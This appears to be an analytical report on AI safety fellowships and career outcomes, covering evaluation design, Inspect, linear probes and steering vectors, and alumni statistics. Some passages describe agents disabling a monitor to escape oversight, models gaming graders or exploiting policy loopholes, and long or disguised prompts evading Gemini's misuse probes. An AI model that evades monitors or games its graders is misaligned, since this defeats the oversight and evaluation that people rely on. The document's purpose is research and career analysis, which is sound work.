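The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, so the score is 62%, plus or minus about 7 points. If a new version scored 66% on another 200 tasks, the 4-point gain wouldn't be enough to be confident that it was better, because the margin on the difference is about 9 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many tasks. Anthropic suggests that product teams start with 20 to 50 tasks, since early changes to an agent often have effects large enough to detect in a small sample.

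Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. An agent that gets a refund right 75% of the time has only a 42% chance (0.75³) of doing so three times in a row. Safety researchers can use the same formula for rare failures. An agent that switches off the monitor in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs.

| Step | Monitoring test | Refund agent | What the evaluator can reuse |
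|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What an agent might do to escape oversight | What customers and company policy require | Very little |
| Tasks | Server jobs with a forbidden shortcut | Complaints and mock orders | How to write, balance and check tasks |
| Agent software | Command line in a sandbox | Billing tools and a simulated customer | Most of the code |
| Grader | Whether the job is done and the monitor is on | Whether the refund is right and the agent followed the rules | The design, but not the individual checks |
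| Score | Success rate and margin | Success rate and margin | Everything |

An evaluator who moves from one job to the other therefore mainly has to learn a new subject and which failures matter in it. Deciding which failures matter can take some judgement. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 helped the customer by using a loophole it found in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic thought its solution was better for the user. The airline might disagree, and a safety researcher might worry about a model that looks for loopholes.

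ARENA's course covers most of this pipeline. In its eighth run, participants' average confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1 out of ten, and their confidence in building an agent rose from 4.5 to 8.3. Some wanted more help telling a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Lacking those skills would be as much of a disadvantage in a product job as in a safety job.

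### How a test becomes a training environment

A test becomes a training environment when someone uses the grader's scores to change the model, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). AI Engineer, which runs a conference for people who build with AI models, gives the example of Harbor. This framework runs an agent on a task, records what it does and checks the result. An engineer can use Harbor only for testing and later train a model on the same task with a separate program.

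Safety groups use these tools too. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, used Harbor to test how well models program. CAIS found several faults in the framework and contributed fixes, which can also help anyone who uses Harbor for training.

If a lab trained an agent on the monitoring tasks and rewarded it for finishing the job with the monitor still on, the agent would probably get better at leaving the monitor on when told to, and also at running servers. Other safety tests would make worse training material. For example, rewarding a model for succeeding on a test of whether it can break into a computer would make it a better attacker.

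A safety evaluator who can write good tasks can sell the same kind of work to a capabilities team. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or buy training environments. An employee of one startup guessed that its customers asked for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as benchmarking ones. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much.

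Most test sets would need changes before they could be used for training. A test can usefully include tasks that every current model fails, but interviewees wanted training tasks to have a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Training also needs a grader that is harder to fool, because reinforcement learning strengthens any trick that earns a reward. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the real fix in a later version of the project and copy it. One startup founder said that securing a task against such cheating takes "many many iterations".

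A model that has trained on a test's tasks may score well on them without being able to handle new ones. A safety organisation that wants its test to stay useful therefore has a reason to keep the tasks away from labs' training teams, whatever it thinks about capabilities work.

People who write tasks don't need to know much machine learning. One founder thought that knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting mattered more, and another interviewee said the best people for the job were probably those who had created benchmarks that others use. A fellow who had published a successful benchmark would fit that description better than someone with a week of practice at ARENA, and OpenAI suggests a benchmark as one possible output of its fellowship. The main bottleneck for several of these companies was managing the people who write tasks and checking their work, and ARENA's evaluations week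 isn't about managing people.

### Evaluation as capabilities and product work

Frontier labs need tests to find out whether a new model is better than the last one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audits one such test, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from real changes to software projects. Frontier models' success rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know how much the scores meant.

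An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each one, running the code where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. Some tests required details that the instructions hadn't mentioned, while others were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Some instructions left out requirements or misled the model. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole benchmark was broken.

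Broken tasks are a much bigger problem than sampling error, which is about 3 points either way for a score of 80.3% on 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect good work, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

OpenAI uses coding tests to report progress with each new model and to make safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It used an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for both purposes, according to its February 2026 article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The article recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. An engineer who repaired the broken tasks in these benchmarks would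 improve the evidence for safety decisions and give capabilities researchers a better target.

Product teams depend on evaluations too. Anthropic built tests for Claude Code, its programming assistant, starting with narrow ones for concise answers and correct file edits, and later added one for whether it makes code more complicated than necessary. Anthropic recommends evaluations partly because product teams can use them to show researchers what to improve, with a score the researchers can try to raise. A company with evaluations can also decide within days whether to switch to a new model, while a competitor without them may need weeks. *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) describes evaluations at the taxi company Lyft that help to decide when a customer-support agent is ready to launch.

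Some jobs consist largely of this work. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a member of Anthropic's Applied AI team, which works between product research and customers and helps companies improve their agents and evaluations. In one of his tests, a newer model seemed much better than its predecessor at querying a database, partly because it limited how much data it requested, which happened to avoid a fault in the testing software. Much of the improvement disappeared once he repaired the fault. A safety evaluator has to find this kind of error before claiming that one model is more dangerous than another.

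Some adverts for training jobs, such as OpenAI's for its post-training role, also ask for the skill. Barber and Denain point to adverts from xAI and Anthropic as evidence that labs are building environments in-house. But many training roles also require years of experience, which can be harder to get than the skill.

### Inspect outside safety

ARENA teaches evaluation with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released to the public in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a *dataset* of inputs with correct answers or grading instructions, a *solver* that gets an answer from the model, and a *scorer* that grades the answer. The library's introductory page, *Inspect*, illustrates these parts with stories in which one person moves an object while another is out of the room. In one, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model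 has to say where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason, answer and then criticise its own answer, and the scorer uses a model to grade the result.

None of these parts is specific to safety. Someone could replace the stories with refund requests and the solver with a customer-service agent, then run the resulting evaluation on models from most large AI companies.

Inspect began as a tool for testing frontier models, and safety organisations rely on it. Apollo Research dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, according to AISI. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

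Companies with no particular interest in safety have adopted Inspect too. Groq, which sells fast access to AI models, built the benchmarking tool OpenBench on Inspect for its own use, then released it publicly in July 2025 with 18 benchmarks (Groq, *OpenBench*). Rootly, which makes software for managing outages, now uses OpenBench to run its own benchmark of how well models handle them. *Introducing vitals, a toolkit for evaluating LLM products in R* (Couch, 2025) announced a version of Inspect for R, a programming language popular with statisticians. Tidyverse, the R project that publishes vitals, recommends it for measuring how a new prompt or model changes a product's quality, cost and speed.

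An ARENA graduate who joined one of these companies would find the software familiar. But a library that simplifies evaluation also makes the skill easier to learn without a fellowship. Groq says a newcomer can run a first benchmark in under a minute, and ARENA participants estimated that the evaluations week saved them little time.

The infrastructure around Inspect is harder to learn than the library itself. AISI has published a guide to its own system, which has to isolate untrusted code, control and record the use of outside models, and run the largest openly available models on supercomputers. AISI says nearly every team attempting serious evaluation has had to build such infrastructure from scratch. Someone who had built it at AISI would have much more to offer a frontier lab than someone who had only written tasks in Inspect, and the guide may make that experience less rare.

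### Probes and steering vectors

Evaluations treat the model as a sealed box, whereas interpretability researchers look at the numbers inside it. At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, x. A *linear probe* multiplies these numbers by a set of weights, w, and averages the results over the n tokens in the text:

f = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ, and P = σ(f + b).

P is the probability that the text has some property, such as being a request for help with a cyberattack. The constant b shifts all the scores up or down, and σ is the function from the reward model that turns any number into a probability. To train the probe, a researcher collects labeled texts and adjusts w and b, without changing the language model, until P is high for texts with the property and low for the others.

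Suppose x has only two numbers and w is (2, −1). A token with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 2.5, and one with (0.5, 1) scores 0. Their average is 1.25. If b is −0.25, then P is σ(1), or about 73%.

A probe only reads the activations, but a *steering vector* changes them. A researcher can make one from texts that have a property and texts that lack it:

v = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it), and x′ = x + αv.

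The model continues from x′ = x + αv instead of x, where α sets how strongly v changes the activation. If formal texts average (2, 1) and informal ones (0, 2), then v is the difference, (2, −1). With α at 0.5, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), and the model should write more formally. If α is too large, the text may become nonsense. A safety researcher could use the same few lines of code to look for a vector that makes a model more honest.

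ARENA also teaches sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder lets a researcher look for concepts without choosing them in advance. An attribution graph links features across a model's layers to suggest how the model produced a particular answer.

### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into a product that people use every day. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's two lead authors, gave talks to participants in both of ARENA's 2026 runs.

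Having a second language model read every request can double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the first. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it reuses numbers that Gemini has already computed. Accuracy is difficult, though, because requests for help with attacks look very similar to requests for help with defence, and Google doesn't want to block paying customers who are fixing their own software.

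| Method | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| The team's selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |

The linear probe, the kind a learner would write first, missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If someone hides 50 malicious tokens that each score 10 among 900,000 tokens that each score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. The selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest, which would be 10 in this example.

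Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. With the better design, the team could train on short prompts only.

The selected probe's overall error was comparable to that of the two larger Gemini models. The team reduced the error further by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the remaining 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide. Disguised attacks were a problem for every method. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

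This is safety work because the probes exist to prevent misuse, but product considerations shaped much of it. When the team set the probes' alarm threshold, it counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and blocking ordinary users is harmful. A product team could use the same method to identify, for example, requests that need a more expensive model.

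Kramár and colleagues' work also shows that building a probe for a product takes much more than knowing the formula. Cybersecurity experts labelled requests, and the team trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and tested the probes on types of data missing from the training set. Much of this is evaluation work. Someone who had trained a probe at ARENA would understand the project immediately and could contribute, but would still have to learn a good deal about data and infrastructure.

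### Interpretability after sparse autoencoders

The commercial case for sparse autoencoders is weaker than the case for probes. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it lowered the priority of autoencoder research. The Gemini probes, which several of the same people worked on, read the activations directly, without an autoencoder.

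ARENA has partly followed this change. For 2026 it added chapters on linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability", but it kept the autoencoders and added attribution graphs. Some participants in the eighth run said they got through only about half of the material intended for the week, so they may have left with less practice in each technique than the syllabus suggests.

A result like DeepMind's makes some of a fellow's knowledge less valuable within a year or two. But someone who has trained an autoencoder knows how to extract activations, store them and fit a model to them, which are all skills needed to train a probe. A fellow who learned mainly how to interpret autoencoder features would have less to reuse.

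Some companies sell interpretability directly. One is Goodfire, a startup that Inspect's documentation lists among the companies that host models for evaluation. Its existence shows that investors expect customers to pay for interpretability, but it doesn't show that many customers already do.

Interpretability could also help labs train better models. If a model acquired an unwanted behavior during training, an engineer might compare its activations before and after, find a direction that had changed, and use it to identify the training examples responsible. This would be much closer to capabilities work than the Gemini probes, because it would improve the model itself. The engineer would also need to understand the training run, and a week of exercises on GPT-2 is limited preparation for that.

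### Which skills carry over more directly

Evaluation engineering carries over more directly than interpretability tooling. When an evaluator changes jobs, the subject of the evaluations changes, but the software, statistics and method of writing tasks stay much the same. A product team may have no use for most of the methods an interpretability researcher knows.

Evaluation skills are useful to more employers than interpretability skills, partly because evaluation requires less access to the model. Almost any company with an AI product can use an evaluator. Lyft, for example, can test a support agent built on another company's model because it only needs to see what the agent does. Using a probe or a steering vector requires the model's activations, which the companies that sell the strongest models don't normally give customers. The employers who can use interpretability are therefore mostly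 frontier labs, specialist startups and companies that run openly available models.

Evaluation also leads more directly to capabilities work than probing does, because labs can train models on evaluation tasks. Probes are more naturally used for monitoring, which protects a product without making the model more capable.

Among interpretability skills, working with probes carries over best, because probes take little compute and Google already uses them in Gemini. Steering vectors are as easy to make as probes, but a company can often get the same effect by changing the model's instructions or fine-tuning it. Skills with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs carry over least, because these tools are most useful for understanding a model, and a product team can usually do its job without that understanding.

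ARENA's evaluation material is more useful to a product team, but the bootcamp adds more for people learning interpretability. Participants in its eighth run thought they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the interpretability material on their own, nearly twice as long as the evaluation material. A product team could teach a good engineer the evaluation material in a week or two.

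## Where fellows go to work

Most people who finish a mentored fellowship go on to work in AI safety, and several counts put the share at about 80%. The number who go into capabilities work is much less clear. For MATS, the best-documented programme, a 2024 survey implies a ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs of about 35 to 1, while Ryan Kidd's 2026 figure is 8 to 1.

### The share who stay in safety

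In early and mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those alumni. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

The independent researchers are the most likely to have moved since, because grants run out. One respondent had found living on short-term grants too stressful and had been applying for safety jobs for years.

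In a later call for applications to its ninth cohort, MATS gave a similar figure, saying that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. In January, MATS (2026) again gave about 80%, but for alumni in general. The earlier wording was better because it left out recent fellows. About three quarters of fellows now continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, during which they are working in safety but haven't yet had to find a job. Neither post gives a response rate, a definition of safety work or the share of alumni working on capabilities.

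The broadest count is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay reviewed their LinkedIn profiles by hand. Of the 647, 218 came from MATS, 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and 31 from PIBBSS, with the rest from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, Tarbell and IAPS. By his preliminary estimate, about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

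Clay rightly calls this result directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of safety work. His data leave out everyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. The data also include current participants, who are in safety by definition. Finally, 11% of the people in his data did another fellowship after the one he was tracking (20% at ERA and 7% at MATS), so some may count as working in safety because they are on their second or third temporary programme.

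Constellation reports a similarly high figure for its own fellowship. According to its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in safety roles, at places including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

These numbers are not very independent, so their agreement is weak confirmation. A third of Clay's profiles are from MATS, and when readers were surprised by his 80%, he defended it partly by pointing out that MATS had found much the same. MATS and Constellation were also advertising for applicants. Still, it would be hard for anyone to arrive at 80% if most fellows left safety within a year or two. The figure is probably about right for people who keep in touch with their programme or list it on their profile, and too high for alumni as a whole.

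Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It says it has also helped "many more" into full-time safety work elsewhere, but gives no figure. According to a copy of an earlier advert on an outside job board, over 40% of the first cohort had joined Anthropic full-time, but the copy does not specify whether they all worked on safety.

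Anthropic does not promise anyone a job, but it said in a 2025 advert that past collaborations provide substantial evidence of whether someone would be a good hire. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that at most half of the fellows in earlier cohorts received an offer. Over 35% joined Anthropic, so most of those with an offer must have accepted it.

Anthropic's figure is weaker evidence about drift than a survey would be. It covers the first job after the fellowship, so a fellow who joined a safety team in 2025 and moved to a product team in 2026 would still count. It also leaves out where the other fellows went. As the reinforcement learning and performance workstreams produce alumni, it would help if Anthropic reported how many of them it hires and for which teams. OpenAI has no placement record yet because its pilot fellowship began in September 2026.

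### The share in capabilities work

In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working or interning on AI capabilities.

MATS first published a figure of 7%, which counted five people, and then corrected it. Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24. Two of the other three first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS kept all three in the report for transparency. Two of the three were working on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is capabilities work on almost any definition.

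If we add the two latecomers, the share is 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers this figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late. That objection is fair, but it would be useful to know what those alumni were doing, since late respondents are probably a better guide to the people who never answered than prompt respondents are.

Even without this problem, one case is very little evidence. If the 72 were a random sample from a large group of alumni, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 7.5%.

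Kidd said his 8:1 ratio came from MATS's "longitudinal" career data, meaning data that follow the same people over time. He did not say how many alumni were counted, when they were counted or what qualified as a capabilities role. The data may come from a project that MATS mentioned when it published the 2024 survey. A reader asked how many alumni had gone to work at labs in any role, and MATS replied that it was looking up each person's employer separately. The survey was incomplete, but people's employers were usually public.

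If that is the source, the two ratios differ partly because MATS obtained them in different ways. The 35:1 ratio compares the 35 respondents who reported safety jobs with the one who reported a capabilities job. Including the independent researchers would make it 56:1. The 8:1 ratio would also cover later cohorts, later jobs, and people who didn't answer the survey.

Kidd's 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities roles implies a much higher share in capabilities than 1.4%. If 80% of alumni are in safety roles, 10% are in capabilities roles. If the ratio leaves out independent researchers and only about half of alumni have safety *jobs*, as in 2024, the capabilities share is about 6%. Of the roughly 446 alumni MATS had in January 2026, these shares would be 27 to 45 people. Kidd has also said that very few alumni do capabilities work at frontier labs. Both statements can be true if most of the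 capabilities jobs are at smaller companies, but he hasn't published a breakdown.

MATS itself is not satisfied with its data. Its September job advert, *Impact Analyst* (2026), offers $140,000 to $185,000 a year for someone to take charge of the data. In it, MATS says that it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research, and that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will decide what data to collect about fellows' careers and how often, verify the data that MATS gathers automatically, and find, clean and consolidate its historical records.

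Kidd quoted the 8:1 ratio from records that MATS still wanted to clean and check, so outsiders should treat it as an estimate by someone with good access to the facts.

Clay's data provide a third estimate. A commenter on his post thought the critical unanswered question was how many fellows work for frontier labs, at which labs and in which roles. Clay replied that he had estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. The 80% of fellows who work in safety outnumber this group by about 18 to 1.

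The 4.5% only approximates the share of fellows doing capabilities work, because it may include people who do policy or operations at a lab and it misses capabilities work everywhere else. It also averages very different programmes. GovAI's fellows mostly study policy and Tarbell's are journalists, so few of either could get jobs training models. If all 30 or so people counted had come through MATS, they would be about 13% of its profiles. The commenter asked for a breakdown by company and type of role, and Clay offered to look at the question again.

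The frontier-lab figures in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned web analysis of MATS's 2025 survey, are hard to believe. Its percentages imply that, of the 106 respondents it sorts by cohort, 86 worked at a frontier lab and 101 at an AI safety organisation, so at least 81 would have to be in both groups. Some overlap is reasonable, because a lab's safety team could count as a safety organisation. But having four fifths of alumni at frontier labs would not fit with Clay's finding that most fellows in safety work at nonprofits, or with the analysis's own summary, in which 50–80% or more of respondents work for safety nonprofits or companies. The analysis may misclassify some employers.

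### How a few people change the ratio

The first four MATS programmes had about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them did not answer the survey in time. The true share in alignment work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 was working in safety, to 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

Respondents might differ from non-respondents in either direction. Someone who has joined a capabilities team may not want to tell MATS, while someone happily employed at a safety organisation may be too busy to fill in a form. The first effect seems larger, since people who still feel part of a programme are more likely to answer its survey.

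The ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs is even more sensitive to small changes than the safety share, because there are so few capabilities jobs. The first two rows below use MATS's survey, and the rest are invented to show how easily the ratio changes.

| Assumption | Safety jobs | Capabilities jobs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 72 respondents | 35 | 1 | 35:1 |
| The same, with the two late capabilities answers added | 35 | 3 | 12:1 |
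| All alumni, if 34 of the 85 others had safety jobs and 8 had capabilities jobs | 69 | 9 | 8:1 |
| The 72 respondents, after three move from safety to capabilities | 32 | 4 | 8:1 |
| The 72 respondents, with five lab jobs reclassified as capabilities | 30 | 6 | 5:1 |

In the third row, fewer than one in ten of the missing alumni work in capabilities, and we already know of two who do. In the fourth, just over 4% of the people with safety jobs move to capabilities each year for two years. Ordinary non-response or a few job changes would therefore be enough to produce Kidd's 8:1, and both have probably happened. The ratio doesn't require a dramatic change since 2024 or any dishonesty in the survey.

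The surveys reach people early, so they can miss later job moves. The most recent alumni in the 2024 survey had finished less than a year before. One respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join an Anthropic team that deliberately builds misaligned models to study them. Their reasons included doing useful alignment research, but also gaining engineering experience at a frontier lab, building career capital and saving money. This is a sensible plan for a safety researcher, but if the experience led to a capabilities job in 2026, the 2024 survey would still count the person as working in safety.

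None of these ratios measures how many people a programme *adds*, which the break-even condition requires. In the advert for an analyst, MATS says its standard is "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts". Kidd has said that MATS emphasises accelerating people over converting them, and that some applicants it rejects already have safety research experience. On that account, many alumni now in safety would have entered the field without MATS, but later.

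Kidd has also considered the case for a randomised trial, in which MATS would choose by lot among suitable applicants for a cohort of 100 or more and learn the results after 6 to 18 months. Such a trial could show whether MATS helps people publish papers or find safety jobs, but it would be much less informative about capabilities work. If 10 of 100 fellows and 5 of 100 rejected applicants went into capabilities work, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so MATS couldn't be confident that the difference was more than chance. Eighteen months is also too short to see people leave after their second or third year. The trial would have to run for several cohorts and follow everyone for longer.

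### Which jobs count as safety

In the 2024 survey, alumni classified their own jobs. MATS told the reader who asked about labs that people on labs' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", and that some had also chosen "capabilities". Choosing both is consistent with Kidd's view that all safety work is capabilities work, but anyone who did so is counted on both sides of the ratio.

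Clay classified the 647 profiles himself, and told a commenter that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". A LinkedIn profile often gives only an employer and a title such as "member of technical staff", which could describe someone who studies deception or someone who makes training runs faster.

Jobs in safeguards are hard to classify, even for someone who knows exactly what the person does. One fellow at Anthropic developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. The method can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a handful of examples. Anthropic says this work became a key part of the protections under which it releases its more dangerous models. It is safety work because its purpose is to prevent harm, but it also allowed Anthropic to sell a model that the company's own rules might otherwise have kept off the market.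 A critic who mainly wants AI development to slow down could reasonably count it as capabilities or product work.

Post-training work is even harder to classify, because the same team may make a model both more honest and better at spreadsheets. An alumnus who trains Claude with RLHF, which Anthropic calls an alignment method, could tick "alignment" in good faith, and a sceptical researcher using LinkedIn could just as honestly record "capabilities". Moving five such people from alignment to capabilities changes the 2024 ratio from 35:1 to 5:1, as the last row of the table shows. If they were counted as product staff instead, and the ratio excluded product work, it would be 30:1.

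Startups raise the same problem. One respondent in 2024 was co-founding a "for-profit AI safety company with a product". MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded safety organisations or research teams, and what those organisations sell could change a lot in a few years.

Most of these cases have no correct answer, but a programme could publish a table of its alumni's employers and teams, without names, and let readers apply their own definitions. The table would need to count product work separately, which neither MATS's two-way ratio nor Clay's estimate does. Without that count, we can't tell how many fellows end up improving chatbots for customers, which is half of what people want to know when they ask whether these skills transfer.

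### Why few fellows go straight into production jobs

The best evidence about product work comes from employers. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what safety organisations needed from the people it trains. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical safety, with fewer on governance.

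Teichman found that safety research and production work are separate jobs at frontier labs. Researchers try out new ideas, and other engineers build the successful ones into the models and systems that customers use. Those engineers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to the report, people can't learn to manage these trade-offs outside a frontier lab, and the work requires senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop.

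Labs therefore fill these production roles mostly from their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. For safety research, labs will consider outside candidates who have a particular expertise, such as evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to the mission. Moving straight from a fellowship into production is much harder.

This fits with what AI companies ask for in job adverts and with the fellows' backgrounds. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median MATS fellow was 27, and that 20% did not yet have a bachelor's degree. Few people that young have spent many years on a large commercial codebase. A fellowship can even slow the progress of someone with that experience. One respondent to the 2024 survey, a former machine-learning engineer, thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job,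 where the technical problems were harder. The work at MATS was faster and less concerned with the underlying systems.

We should be cautious about drawing conclusions from 23 conversations. MATS presents the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and does not say how many of the interviewees worked at frontier labs. The finding is also limited to engineers who put *safety* measures into production at frontier labs. The interviewees were mostly people who hire for safety work or fund it, and they may know less about how a lab staffs its coding assistant or sales tools. Ordinary product teams probably value the same experience, but Teichman didn't set out to ask them. Outside the frontier labs, a small company that needs someone to test a customer-service agent may be glad to hire a fellow.

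The barrier also applies mainly to the first job. Labs fill their production roles from internal candidates, including fellows who have joined a research team. So the interviews are good evidence against a direct route from fellowships to product teams at labs, but weak evidence against a route through a safety team. Anthropic hires over a third of its fellows into safety work.

One of the report's recommendations could lower the barrier. Employers said that fellows struggled to navigate large codebases, so MATS suggests giving them shared computing clusters and large model codebases to work on together, as engineers do in a company. Fellows would propose changes to each other's code and learn to coordinate a project with many contributors. This would make them more useful to safety teams, but it would also give them some of the experience that now separates them from production engineers,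 which would strengthen the critics' case against fellowships.

The interviews also help explain why some trained people fail to find safety jobs while the field is growing. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. But organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise new staff, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision. They often rely on a reference from a researcher they trust, which fellows can get from a MATS mentor but usually not from a month at ARENA. The surveys record very little about which junior applicants look for work elsewhere after every safety team turns them down.

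### From product work to safety and security

If labs fill their safety production roles from their existing engineers, people are also moving from ordinary engineering into safety work. They may never have attended a fellowship, in which case alumni surveys would not include them.

In a single reorganisation in August 2026, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is roughly twice as many people as its fellowship has supplied to the company's safety teams, which would be about 70 if 35% of the 200 or so participants joined them. Some of the 200 may not have finished the fellowship yet.

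The comparison is rough because only part of the transfer was into safety work. Engineers who protect a model from theft may prevent serious harm, but those who keep a service running are doing product work under the definition used here, and privacy work could count as either. Product engineers also don't become alignment researchers by changing teams. The transfer does show that much of the skill involved is general software engineering, so a company can reassign engineers within weeks when its priorities change. It could move the same engineers back to product work just as quickly, along with any former fellows who had joined them.

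## What a conceptual or independent curriculum would gain and cost

A fellowship that replaced its coding exercises with theory would leave its fellows less prepared for capabilities and product work, but perhaps not for long. Participants in ARENA's seventh run thought that learning the whole course alone would have taken them about 9.4 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. If they are right, a theorist who later wanted a capabilities job could learn what ARENA teaches in about ten weeks. For someone who would otherwise spend five years in that job, the delay would remove less than 4% of that time.

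### What ten weeks of self-study leaves out

This calculation assumes that the theorist would do the studying. ARENA asked participants how long the material would take them, not how likely they were to finish it. One wrote, "I don't think I would have succeeded remotely." For such a person, the course does much more than save a few weeks, and a programme without the exercises might keep them out of capabilities work altogether.

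But people are more likely to study alone if they have a strong reason to, and AI companies' salaries are one. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab can expect about $350,000 a year. Ten weeks of exercises is little work for that salary, at least for someone who already has the engineering experience labs ask for.

ARENA also provides things that people can't get from its website. It asked all 29 participants for the most valuable thing they had gained and counted 46 items in their answers. Machine-learning skills came up 14 times, personal connections 12 times, and confidence to take on safety work 12 times. The rest were better career prospects and the capstone project. A theory course in the same London office could supply most of the connections and some of the confidence.

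The connections matter more for safety jobs than for capabilities jobs, because safety organisations rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. Coding skill matters for both and is easier to get elsewhere. Leaving out the exercises would therefore slightly reduce movement into capabilities work, mainly among people who would never have learned the material on their own.

### Demand for Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

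The main drawback of a conceptual curriculum is that fewer employers want the skills it teaches. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for MATS, and divided safety researchers into three types. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and build on an existing research agenda. *Connectors* link theory to experiments and create new agendas. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research, but contribute most by managing people and projects.

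| Type of organisation or work in 2024 | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small organisations form around one Connector's idea and have little use for a second. One of the interviewers said afterwards that many people had asked for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. The study also found few openings for theoretical work that isn't closely linked to current AI systems, and suggested that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors.

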